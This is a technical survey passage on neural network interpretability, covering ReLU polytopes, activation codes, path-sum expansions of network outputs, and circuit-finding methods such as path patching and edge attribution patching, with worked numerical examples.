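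The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and the origin. They seemed to form a shell around the origin in every direction tested, including random ones, and untrained networks had no such shell. When the vector was scaled up, it crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, but the predicted class still changed often. Black and colleagues counted the prediction as only partly confirmed, because polytope boundaries seemed to mark how far a vector could shrink before its meaning changed but not how far it could grow.

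The geometry of ReLU networks helps explain this. Polytopes are convex and finite in number, so a vector that keeps growing in one direction must end up in a polytope it never leaves. The predicted class can still change there. Suppose that, within one polytope, scaling a vector by λ gives two classes scores of 3 + 2λ and 1 + 3λ. The first class leads 5 to 4 at λ = 1, and the second leads 10 to 9 at λ = 3, although no gate has changed.

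### The LayerNorm objection

Nanda also objected that the scaling problem may hardly arise in transformers, because layer normalization (LayerNorm) rescales the residual stream before each block processes it. Rescaling does not affect features that are directions, but if features are polytopes, it could move a vector into a different one. The scaling factor is also hard for the network to control, because it depends on all the features present. Nanda argued that this should push training strongly toward meaningful directions.

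Sharkey agreed that this seemed reasonable but replied that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. For example, if every boundary passed through the origin, each polytope would extend outward without limit and amount to a range of directions. The layers would still be nonlinear, and an explanation would still have to account for that. Nanda answered that the directions view already does, because it treats nonlinear steps as how a network turns one set of meaningful directions into another. All ReLU networks have polytopes, even untrained ones, so the question is whether polytopes make a trained network easier to understand.

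A later forum post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, explains that LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and rescales the result to a fixed length, so all vectors that point the same way become the same point on a sphere. For a single MLP block, the affine map therefore depends only on the vector's direction. The polytopes still exist, but as patches on the sphere.

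A reader commented under the post that this holds only for the direction of the whole vector, and the author agreed. When several features are present, the strength of each one still matters. Suppose that a simplified LayerNorm only rescales vectors to length 1, and that a unit switches on when the first entry of the rescaled vector is above 0.8. The vectors (1, 0) and (5, 0) both become (1, 0), so the unit is on for both. Adding a second feature, (0, 1), gives (1, 1) and (5, 1), whose first entries after rescaling are about 0.71 and 0.98, so the unit is now off for the first vector and on for the second.

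The result does not extend to codes for several layers. Suppose again that the stream is (1, 0) or (5, 0), and that an MLP block adds (0, 1) to it. The block's gates are the same in both cases, but the next block receives (1, 1) or (5, 1), and its gates can differ. A code that spans several layers can therefore depend on the length of the stream vector, even though each block rescales its input.

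### Why clusters do not separate features

Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes were worth the added difficulty. They thought polytopes gave a more complete description than directions, but clusters of codes did not break a representation into features that people could understand one at a time.

Clustering is limited because it puts each input into only one group. Suppose that pictures vary in two ways, with 20 kinds of animal and 10 kinds of background. Every picture could be described with 30 features, two of them active at a time. Clustering could need 200 groups, one for each combination, and nothing in the list would show that two groups contained the same animal. Sharkey wrote in reply to another comment that a cluster may mean one thing at one level of abstraction and still combine several features at a lower level.

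Sparse dictionaries of directions, like those sparse autoencoders learn, allow several features to be active at once. Black and colleagues thought finding such a dictionary was crucial but not enough, because different combinations of features can interfere differently and switch different units on or off. They suggested looking for directions among the activation codes instead of clustering the codes, hoping to capture both the features and how they switch units on or off.

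### Codes and larger regions in language models

Even a small transformer produces many distinct codes. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU transformer with about 104,000 parameters to process sequences of brackets, then recorded the codes of its MLP blocks on 220,738 samples. The first block produced 67,313 distinct codes and the second 145,834, an average of about three samples per code and 1.5 samples per code, respectively. A code covering both blocks would repeat no more often than the second block's code. Labeling individual codes is therefore impractical, and any useful unit of interpretation has to group many of them.

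Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found candidates for such groups without using codes. They studied Qwen2 and OLMo language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took two prompts' residual stream vectors at the last token after the first layer and moved from one vector to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they ran the remaining layers and measured how much the final vector had changed.

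The prompts in one pair differed only in their endings, "the street was very" and "the street was in". In a small Qwen2 model, the output for this pair stayed almost constant at first, jumped partway along and then leveled off. For prompts with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly even rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as stable regions, where small changes to the stream have little effect on the output. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and did not occur in models with random weights.

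The path between two prompts with different meanings seemed to cross only one border between stable regions, but hundreds or thousands of gates in the model's last layer differed between the two ends. Janiak and colleagues conclude that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. This fits the idea that meaning belongs to groups of polytopes, but it also suggests that most gate changes matter little on their own.

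But they compared gates only at the ends of the path, so their count does not show where the gates changed. If most of them changed together at the jump, polytope boundaries would be concentrated at the border between stable regions, as Black and colleagues would expect. If they changed evenly along the path, Hamming distance would be a poor guide to meaning. Counting gate changes at each of the 50 steps would distinguish these possibilities.

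### Signs and magnitudes

None of these experiments shows how much of a network's behavior depends on the gates and how much on the magnitudes, which a code leaves out. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in image classifiers, using codes that covered every hidden layer. They wrote each unit's output as a sign times a magnitude. For a ReLU unit, the sign is equivalent to the gate. The method also works for smooth functions such as GELU, whose output has the same sign as its input.

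They first repeated the nearest-neighbor test on the last layer's signs, using 540 networks of three types. Nearest neighbors on the signs were about as accurate as the networks when the networks were deep and wide enough, but clearly less accurate when the networks were small.

They then changed signs and magnitudes separately while the networks ran. Flipping a random 20% of the signs in every layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, the level of chance. In the other test, they replaced every magnitude in every layer with a random number and restored each unit's original sign. A residual network, whose layers add to a running vector much as a transformer's do, still classified 93% to 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Networks without residual connections lost about two percentage points of accuracy with the tanh activation function, but 32 to 36 points with SiLU, GELU or ReLU.

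The sign-flipping test is more severe than the magnitude test. A flipped sign affects all later layers, whereas the magnitude test restores the correct signs at every layer, including the last hidden one, whose signs alone are enough to classify the image. Flipping the sign of an active ReLU unit also gives it a value it could never produce, such as −3 instead of 3. Göring and colleagues state that their magnitude test does not show whether a network could arrive at the right signs without the right magnitudes. In a normal run, the network needs both signs and magnitudes, because each layer computes its signs from the previous layer's full outputs.

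In one experiment, researchers trained networks with a penalty for giving images of the same class similar codes, or patterns of signs across layers. Accuracy on the training images stayed high, but accuracy on new images fell sharply. This is better evidence that shared codes help a network generalize than a cluster plot is, because the researchers changed the codes during training and measured the effect.

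Most of the evidence from language models concerns one layer at a time. *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* (2023) computes a few statistics from each MLP's polytopes, including the sign pattern at each token, and uses them to classify prompts. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports that information about 175 concepts can be read from the signs of MLP neurons. These results are correlations and do not show that the neurons cause the model to represent a concept.

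Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied what particular gates do in GPT-2 Small, counting a neuron as on if its output was above 0.1. In the last layer, seven neurons were on for most tokens. An eighth was on for 94.7% of tokens when all seven were off, but for only 0.5% when all seven were on. Removing the whole MLP block raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 43.3% when all seven were off and by 10.1% when all seven were on. An untrained copy of the model had no such pattern.

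Balogh then tried to predict from the neurons whether a token needed the block's nonlinear processing. On and off states gave 79.2% accuracy and full activations gave 78.8%, so the magnitudes did not improve this prediction. The magnitudes did help predict the size of the block's correction. Full activations explained 36% of the variation in size, and on and off states explained 22%.

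## Writing a network's output as a sum over paths

We can write a ReLU network's output exactly as a sum with one term for each path. The sum shows how gates and weights together produce a particular output, whereas scrambling the network's signs or magnitudes shows only how much its accuracy depends on each.

### Expanding the small network

A ReLU unit's output equals its gate times its weighted sum:

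output = gate × (bias + Σ weight × output of an earlier unit)

The earlier units' outputs have the same form, so one can substitute the formula into itself, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs and biases remain. For the small two-input network from the earlier sections, with g standing for a unit's gate, the result is

y = 2g(k₁)[g(h₁)x₁ + g(h₂)x₂ − 1.5] + g(k₂)[g(h₁)x₁ − g(h₂)x₂]

Multiplying out the brackets gives five terms, and each term belongs to one path. The general form for a ReLU network is

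y = Σₚ xₚ wₚ gₚ

where xₚ is the input at the start of path p, wₚ is the product of the weights along the path, and gₚ is the product of its gates. gₚ is 1 if every unit on the path is on, and 0 otherwise. A bias counts as a path that starts from a constant input of 1 and has the bias as its first weight. The table leaves out connections with a weight of zero.

| Path | Product of weights | Term at (2, 1) | Term at (0.8, 0.4) |
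|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → k₁ → y | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 | 0 |
| x₁ → h₁ → k₂ → y | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| x₂ → h₂ → k₁ → y | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x₂ → h₂ → k₂ → y | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| constant → k₁ → y | −1.5 × 2 = −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | | 4 | 0.4 |

Both totals match the network's actual outputs. The sum is exact because every step of the substitution is an equality. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves this by induction, showing that if the formula holds for all the units that feed into a given unit, it also holds for that unit. The proof covers networks with skip connections and max-pooling, but not attention. In max-pooling, a path stays open only if it comes through the unit with the largest value.

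The sum is linear in the inputs (counting the constant as one of them) only while the gates stay fixed. Doubling the input from (2, 1) to (4, 2) leaves all four gates on, so it doubles the four terms that start from x₁ and x₂. The constant's term stays at −3, and the output is 11. Shrinking the input from (2, 1) to (0.8, 0.4) switches k₁ off, so the output is 0.4 rather than the −0.2 that the old gates would give.

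Adding up the terms that start from the same input gives back the affine map for the activation code. At (2, 1), the paths from x₁ have weights 2 and 1, the paths from x₂ have weights 2 and −1, and the constant contributes −3, so y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 3. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019), in *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, use these totals to describe any unit in a network by a single weight vector and bias, and point out that the weight vector is the gradient of the unit's weighted sum with respect to the input. The totals leave out detail that the separate paths contain. For example, the total for x₂ is 1, but x₂ raises the output through k₁ and lowers it through k₂.

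Path products also remove an arbitrary choice in how a network's weights represent its function. If we double the weights and bias going into k₁ and halve its output weight, the function and every path product stay the same. In *Path-conditioned training*, Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) use path products to choose among such equivalent sets of weights before training. On CIFAR-10, their choice let a network reach the usual accuracy in 1.5 times fewer passes through the data.

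### Separating the gates from the weights

Each term in the sum is the product of xₚgₚ, which depends on the input, and wₚ, which does not. In *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) collect these factors into two vectors with one entry per path. The neural path feature φ(x) holds the values xₚgₚ, and the neural path value v holds the weight products wₚ. For the networks they study, which have no biases, the output is the inner product φ(x) · v.

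The neural path kernel measures how similar two inputs are by taking the inner product of their path features. It simplifies to

φ(x) · φ(x′) = (x · x′) × Λ(x, x′)

where Λ is the number of paths from any one input entry that are active for both x and x′. In a fully connected network, one finds Λ by counting the units in each layer that are on for both inputs and multiplying the counts. Take (2, 1) and (1, 2) in the small network, with codes 1111 and 1110, ignoring the bias but including zero-weight connections. Two first-layer units and one second-layer unit are on for both, so Λ = 2 × 1 = 2. The inner product of the inputs is 4, so the kernel is 8.

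Because Λ multiplies across layers, it can measure similarity very differently from Hamming distance. Suppose two inputs each activate half the units in each of four layers, and half of those active units are the same in every layer. The inputs then share only (1/2)⁴, or one sixteenth, of their active paths. If any layer has no unit that is active for both inputs, they share no active paths, however similar their codes are in the other layers.

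Lakshminarayanan and Singh analyze an idealized case in which the network is extremely wide, the gates are fixed, and the starting weights are random and independent of the gates. They prove that a small training step on one input then changes the output for another in proportion to this kernel. How much the network's learning from one example carries over to another therefore depends on how similar the inputs are and how many active paths they share.

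To test the role of the gates in ordinary networks, they built pairs of networks with identical shapes. The first network computes the gates, and the second, whose weights start at random, receives the same input but uses the first network's gates instead of its own. They compared an ordinary ReLU network with three arrangements: random gates that never change, gates copied from a trained network and then fixed, and gates learned at the same time as the second network's weights. The last arrangement used soft gates during training. The table gives test accuracy in percent for networks trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm.

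| Network and dataset | Fixed random gates | Fixed learned gates | Gates learned separately | Ordinary ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 96.0 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 69.5 | 72.4 |
| Convolutional with average pooling, CIFAR-10 | 67.1 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 80.3 |

On CIFAR-10, copying the learned gates recovered most of the accuracy that random gates lost. Accuracy rose steadily the longer the original network had trained before its gates were copied. In the network with average pooling, gates copied after 10 passes through the data gave 72%, and gates copied after 60 gave 79.4%. A method equivalent to an infinitely wide convolutional network, whose gates barely change during training, reaches 77.4%. Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the useful information in a trained network is in its gates.

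That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The second network's weights were trained on the labels, so the result shows that learned gates are a good basis for learning new weights, not that the weights matter little. Under a different training algorithm, the convolutional network without average pooling lost about four percentage points when it used copied gates. The copied gates also included those of the last hidden layer, which Srivastava and colleagues had found to be nearly enough on their own to classify MNIST digits, so the experiment doesn't separate the contribution of the earlier gates from that of the last layer's gates.

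The follow-up *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) makes the gates easier to interpret by computing them with a linear network. A second follow-up, *Explicitising The Implicit Intrepretability of Deep Neural Networks Via Duality* (2022), concludes that researchers should not look for interpretability in the weights at all. But gates alone cannot explain an output. In the small network at (2, 1), both paths from x₂ are fully open, and we need the weights to see that one adds 2 and the other subtracts 1.

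### Residual networks

Paths can also run through whole layers instead of single units. In a residual network, each module adds its output to the running vector, so with two modules, f₁ and f₂, the final vector is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, call this the unraveled view. A signal can go through each module or skip it, so n modules give 2ⁿ paths. They label each path with a binary code that records which modules it enters. Unlike an activation code, this label describes a route through the architecture and is the same for every input.

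They then deleted or reordered parts of trained networks to test whether the paths depend on one another. Deleting any one layer of a conventional 15-layer network reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance, because every path went through that layer. Deleting one of the 54 modules in a residual network usually had no noticeable effect. Deleting 10 modules left only about one path in a thousand, but the error rate rose only from about 6% to about 20%. Error also rose gradually as they shuffled more modules.

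Long paths seemed to contribute little to training. Most paths in the 54-module network go through 19 to 35 modules. But almost all of the gradient (the signal that training uses to adjust the weights) came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. Veit and colleagues retrained the network with only 23 randomly chosen modules at each step, so that it mostly used short paths. The retrained network's error rate was 5.96%, about the same as the full network's 6.10%.

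Language models are also fairly robust to such damage. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining.

However, the 2ⁿ paths don't automatically give 2ⁿ terms in a sum, because a nonlinear module's response to a sum generally differs from the sum of its responses to the parts, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*. Suppose y₀ = 1, f₁(y₀) = 1 and f₂(s) = ReLU(s − 1.5). Then f₂(1 + 1) is 0.5, but f₂(1) + f₂(1) is 0. Without further assumptions, the output splits only into the starting vector plus one term per module. Chen and colleagues approximate the modules with truncated Taylor series, which gives 2ⁿ path terms and a remainder that generally doesn't vanish, even with longer series.

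Fixing the gates of a ReLU network makes every module an affine map, so the expansion is exact. In the example, the gate of f₂ is on, so f₂(s) = s − 1.5 for this input. The route that skips f₁ contributes 1 to f₂, the route through f₁ contributes 1, and the bias contributes −1.5, for a total of 0.5. When Veit and colleagues deleted a module, they removed half the terms from the sum, but the deletion could also switch gates in later modules and so change the remaining terms.

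### Paths through attention heads

In a transformer, attention patterns can play the role of gates. Elhage and colleagues show this with small models that have attention blocks but no MLP blocks, and they set aside layer normalization. Let tⱼ stand for token j, E for the matrix that turns tokens into starting vectors, Vₕ for the matrix that determines what head h copies, and U for the matrix that turns the final stream into scores for the next token. With one layer, the scores at token i are

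UEtᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aʰᵢⱼ UVₕEtⱼ

where aʰᵢⱼ is the attention that head h pays from token i to token j. The first term is the direct path, which skips every head and can only predict the next token from the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term is a path from one token through one head. If we record the attention weights on a normal run and then hold them fixed, the scores are a linear function of the tokens.

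Unlike ReLU gates, each head's attention weights for a given token add up to 1, so when one path opens wider, others must narrow.

In a one-layer model, the expansion is readable enough to explain particular mistakes. Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". How strongly it attends to "keep" depends on both "keep" and the current word ("in" or "at"), but which next words it makes more likely depends only on "keep", so it can't match each ending to the right preposition.

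A second layer adds paths that go through one head and then another. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual attention head, and there are many more pairs than heads. To measure the effect of these pairs, they recorded the model's attention patterns and kept them fixed in later runs. In the first of these runs, they saved each head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream, which left only the direct path. In each later run, they added the outputs saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one more head. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads reduced the prediction error very little.

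The heads still worked together. The most important mechanism in that model was the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It relies on a first-layer head that adds information about each token's predecessor to the stream. This information affects where the induction head attends. When the attention patterns are held fixed, that influence is contained in the numbers aʰᵢⱼ and does not appear as a path in the sum.

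The same approach works on full-size language models if we also fix the MLP gates and the normalization factors. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for models including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Each prompt gave one matrix per input token, valid only for that prompt. Together, the matrices reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million.

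Such accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because for any given nonzero input vector, many different matrices give the same output. The matrices also depend on which quantities are fixed. Llama's MLP blocks multiply two quantities that both depend on the input. Golden fixes one of them, but fixing part of the other instead would give different matrices that also reproduce the output exactly. A ReLU network doesn't have this ambiguity inside a polytope, because its gates are constant there.

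### Too many terms to read

Adding a fully connected layer of w units multiplies the number of paths by w, and adding a residual module doubles the number of module-level paths. The table gives counts for several networks. The count for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, comes from Lebeurrier and colleagues, and the others follow from the networks' shapes.

| Network | What a path can go through | Number of paths |
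|---|---|---|
| Small two-input network | Units | 5 |
| Lakshminarayanan and Singh's MNIST network | Units | 2.1 × 10¹¹ per output |
| Veit and colleagues' residual network | Modules | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ |
| GPT-2 Small | Attention heads | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| GPT-2 Small | Attention heads and MLP units | About 10⁵⁵ |
| ResNet-18 | Units | About 10⁵³ |

The MNIST network has 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units, which gives 784 × 128⁴ paths. If half the units in each layer are on, a sixteenth of those paths are active, or about 13 billion. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, and at each layer a path can go through one head or skip them all, so there are 13¹² routes. This last count doesn't include the choice of which tokens a path moves between.

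There are far fewer connections than paths. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested 28,512 possible links between pairs of heads in GPT-2, and 1,051 passed its statistical test. There are fewer weights than paths too. The MNIST network's 210 billion path products per output all come from about 150,000 weights, and changing one weight changes every path that uses it, so the terms are far from independent.

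Gonon and colleagues add up the absolute values of all the path products without listing the paths. They replace each weight and bias with its absolute value, set every input to 1 and run the network once (max-pooling needs a small adjustment). For the small network, this gives 2 × 3.5 + 2 = 9, which equals 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 3. But this total doesn't reflect which paths are open or which ones cancel. When Gonon and colleagues used it to bound how much worse ResNet-18 would do on new images than on its training images, the bound was roughly 30 orders of magnitude too large.

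Even for one input, individual terms can be misleading because they cancel. At (2, 1), the absolute values of the five terms add up to 12, but the output is 4. In an image classifier, each term also starts from a single pixel, which means little by itself. The sum also takes the gates as given, so it doesn't explain why the network switched those particular units on, which is much of what we want to understand.

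*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) offers one test of whether a description adds understanding: it should let us prove something about the model with less computation. In experiments on one-layer attention-only transformers that find the largest number in a list, better understanding of the mechanism led to shorter proofs of the model's accuracy. A full list of paths fails this test because it is far longer than the computation it describes. Elhage and colleagues had a similar problem even with one layer, where the full table of what a single head copies has about 2.5 billion entries, one for each pair of tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000.

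A useful explanation therefore has to group paths or leave most of them out. Choosing which ones to keep requires more than matching the output. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that searching for a small set of units that preserves the output can select units that were off in the original run.

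## Measuring how much a path matters

A better way to choose among paths is to score how much each one contributed to the original output. Researchers do this either by changing the signal on a path and rerunning part of the network, or by using gradients to estimate the effect of such a change. Most are looking for a circuit, which is a small set of components and the connections between them, called edges, that accounts for one behavior.

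### Path patching

Path patching overwrites the signal on one path and leaves the other paths unchanged, so it can show whether an early attention head affects the output directly or through some later block. Ablating the head doesn't distinguish these two cases.

In a residual network with two modules, the input x reaches the output by four paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give each path its own copy of the input:

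y = x₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂ + f₁(x₃))

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. Suppose that f₁(x) = x and f₂(s) = ReLU(s − 3), that the original input is 2, and that a contrasting input is 0. To patch the path that goes through f₁ and then f₂:

1. Run the network on both inputs. On 2, f₁ outputs 2, f₂ receives 4 and outputs 1, and y = 5. On 0, both modules output 0.
2. Change x₃ to 0 and keep the other three copies at 2.
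3. Recompute f₂, which now receives 2 + 0 and outputs 0.
4. Compare the outputs. y is now 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, so the path's effect is 1.

Overwriting f₁'s output everywhere would give y = 2, an effect of 3. Path patching shows that 1 of that 3 comes through f₂ and the other 2 come directly from f₁.

In a transformer, researchers have to decide which routes count as part of the path. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced path patching, measures how one attention head affects a later component. It changes the first head's output, freezes all the other heads at their original values, and recomputes the MLP blocks and normalization. It then saves the input that the later component would receive and inserts it into a final run. The measured effect therefore includes routes through MLP blocks but excludes routes through other heads. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) patches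 only the direct path from a component to the output scores, which shows what the component contributes without further processing by later layers.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching to test whole explanations. An explanation is a list of paths that supposedly matter. They feed the contrasting input to every path that is not on the list, and if the list is right, the output should stay the same. They report

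proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unlisted paths patched) / (average change in a baseline)

where the baseline patches every path under study. The result can be negative if the explanation does worse than the baseline.

Researchers tested the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In the simplest version of this account, an induction head gets each token's predecessor from one first-layer head and everything else directly from the tokens. These paths explained only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads did. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current token raised this to 48.6%, and allowing the induction heads to match several recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%.

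To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at words the patched model predicted worse than the original. Many had appeared earlier in the text. One head seemed to copy words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding words matched. Adding the paths for this copying brought the total to 73.5%. The simple account correctly described part of what the heads did but left out most of it.

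A high score shows that the listed paths are enough to reproduce the output, but the list may still be incomplete. Suppose nine identical units determine an output by majority vote. Any five of them are enough to determine the result, so a list of five would score 100% while leaving out four units that contribute equally.

### Estimating effects with gradients

Path patching needs new computation for every path or edge, and GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP blocks. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all of them at once with edge attribution patching (EAP). The score for an edge is

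(a′ − a) · g

where a is the sending component's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on a contrasting prompt, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the final measure changes with the receiving component's input. One run on each prompt gives every a and a′. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses to adjust weights, gives every g. The cost therefore doesn't grow with the number of edges tested, apart from multiplying the numbers together.

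The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from a to a′. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, where y = 2k₁ + k₂, the input (2, 1) gives k₁ a sum of 1.5. Its gate is on, so y changes by 2 for each unit of change in the sum. If a contrasting input makes h₁ zero, EAP gives the edge from h₁ to k₁ a score of (0 − 2) × 2 = −4. Patching that edge lowers y by only 3, because k₁ reaches zero along the way and cannot fall further.

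EAP makes the opposite error when a unit starts on a flat part of its activation function. For the input (0.8, 0.4), k₁ is off and its gradient is zero, so EAP gives both edges into it a score of zero, whatever the contrasting input is. But with (2, 1) as the contrasting input, patching either edge would switch k₁ on. The same error affects fully active units if their activation function levels off at the top. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) points out that such units can be crucial and still have gradients near zero, so EAP may leave gaps in the middle of a circuit.

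The choice of output measure can cause the same problem. A common measure is how far the patched model's predictions diverge from the original model's (the KL divergence). On the original run the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero and EAP gives no information.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and EAP's scores were on average about twice the true effects. On two of three tasks, EAP was still better than the leading automated patching method at recovering circuits that people had found by hand. A roughly correct ranking of edges is apparently enough for this, and the circuits found by hand were imperfect.

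### Averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients reduce both errors by averaging the gradient over several points on a straight line between the two inputs, instead of using only the gradient at the original input. For language models, these points are weighted averages of the two prompts' token embeddings. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply this to edges and call the method EAP-IG.

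The table shows the result for the small network, with (0.8, 0.4) as the original input and (2, 1) as the contrasting one. k₁ switches on one sixth of the way from the first to the second, so the average gradient is 2 × 5/6, or about 1.67.

| Edge patched | True change in y | EAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ → k₁ | 1.8 | 0 | 2.0 |
| h₂ → k₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Both | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

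The integrated scores add up to the true joint change, but they don't exactly match the effect of patching each edge alone. The average is also approximate in practice. Hanna and colleagues compute it from five points, which here would give scores of 1.92 and 0.96.

"Have Faith in Faithfulness" tested EAP-IG on six tasks with GPT-2 Small. For each task, it kept the edges with the highest scores, overwrote all the others with values from a contrasting prompt, and measured what fraction of the model's behavior remained. Circuit researchers usually call this fraction faithfulness, but "recovery" is a better name because the fraction measures only how closely the circuit's output matches the model's.

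EAP and EAP-IG differed most on grammar and categories. When the task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's behavior until they had 1,000 edges, partly because they lacked an essential edge from the input to the first MLP block. EAP-IG found that edge. When the task was to name a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), a version of EAP-IG recovered the model's full behavior with 2,000 edges, while EAP recovered about half.

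EAP-IG did not perform best on every task. In indirect object identification, a much-studied task, a model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived, John handed the keys to" with "Mary". On this task, both gradient methods leveled off at a recovery of about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's scores were not consistently closer to the true effects than EAP's, but they correlated better with those effects and identified more of the 50 or so most important edges.

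EAP-GP, a newer variant, replaces the straight line between the inputs with a different route for the average, which should have less of its length in flat regions. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tested EAP-GP on two tasks, and it did no better than EAP-IG on either.

### Critical pathways in image classifiers

Khakzar and colleagues looked for pathways in image classifiers, meaning sets of units that connect the input to the output. Earlier researchers had searched for the smallest set of units that preserved the network's output for an image, a procedure known as pruning. But removing a unit can switch on others that were off. For the input (1, 2) in the small network, k₂ is off because its sum is 1 − 2 = −1. Without h₂ the sum is 1, and k₂ switches on. A search that checks only the final output can therefore include k₂ in the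 pathway, although k₂ was off in the original run.

To show how often pruning can keep units that were originally off, Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm that removes only active units, starting with the least important. They ran it on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, for 1,000 photographs, and kept 10% of the units. About 69% of those had originally been off. Because the algorithm was designed to fail, this figure shows what the pruning objective allows, not what usually happens. An existing pruning method did much better when its search started from the full network, but about 8% of the units it kept had still been off.

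One method scores each unit's contribution and keeps the units with the highest scores. The contribution can be estimated by multiplying the unit's activation by its gradient, or by averaging the gradient as the activation rises from zero. Both estimates are zero for any unit that is off.

Khakzar and colleagues examined what a pathway responded to by generating images that maximized the network's output when only that pathway was available. For a photograph of figs, the pathways chosen by contribution produced recognizable figs, even with 2% of the units. Most of the pathways chosen by pruning produced images close to noise.

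They also used the pathways to find important pixels. They deleted the pixels that a pathway marked as most important and retrained the classifier on the altered images. Its accuracy fell further than when they scored the pixels directly with the same two formulas, and about as far as with Grad-CAM, a popular method for highlighting image regions. They did not run this test on the pruned pathways, so the evidence against those pathways comes from the count of inactive units and the generated images.

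How often inputs take a path does not show how much the path contributes to the network's answer. In *PathFinder*, İrsoy and Alpaydın (2022) group each layer's activation vectors into clusters and record which clusters an image passes through. In their MNIST network, four sequences of clusters covered 97.3% of the training images of the digit 0. This describes common paths well, but they did not intervene on the paths to test whether the network's answer depended on them.

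### Choosing a baseline

Khakzar and colleagues' rule that inactive units contribute nothing depends on comparing each unit with zero. They argue that zero is a natural baseline for a ReLU unit because it means the unit's feature is absent. With a different baseline, an inactive unit can matter a great deal. In the small network, k₁ is off for the input (0.8, 0.4). If the baseline is k₁'s value for the input (2, 1), being off lowers y by 3.

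Every patching or gradient score is a comparison with a baseline, such as zero, the component's average output, or its output on another prompt. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt, and later layers rely on that constant. Replacing the output with zero may badly damage the model's performance, but replacing it with its average or its value on another prompt changes nothing. Zero ablation therefore tends to identify components the model needs to work at all, while patching from a contrasting prompt identifies components that carry the information that differs between the two prompts.

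Averages can also be unnatural. A component that outputs either 0 or 10 may average 5, a value that later layers never receive in normal use. Hanna and colleagues think that averages nonetheless work reasonably well in practice. They also cite advice against using zeros, which can break a model even when the ablated components don't matter for the task.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show how much the baseline can change the answer. They gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. They then replaced the output of one attention head with its output on a different version of the prompt. The chance of a number fell to 82.5% when that version had random noise added to its input, but only to 88.0% when it contained a different number. They interpret this to mean that the head helps the model recognize that there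 is a number but doesn't carry information about which number it is. When they replaced the outputs of all the heads, the chance fell to 26.9% with the noisy prompt and stayed at 88.1% with the prompt containing a different number.

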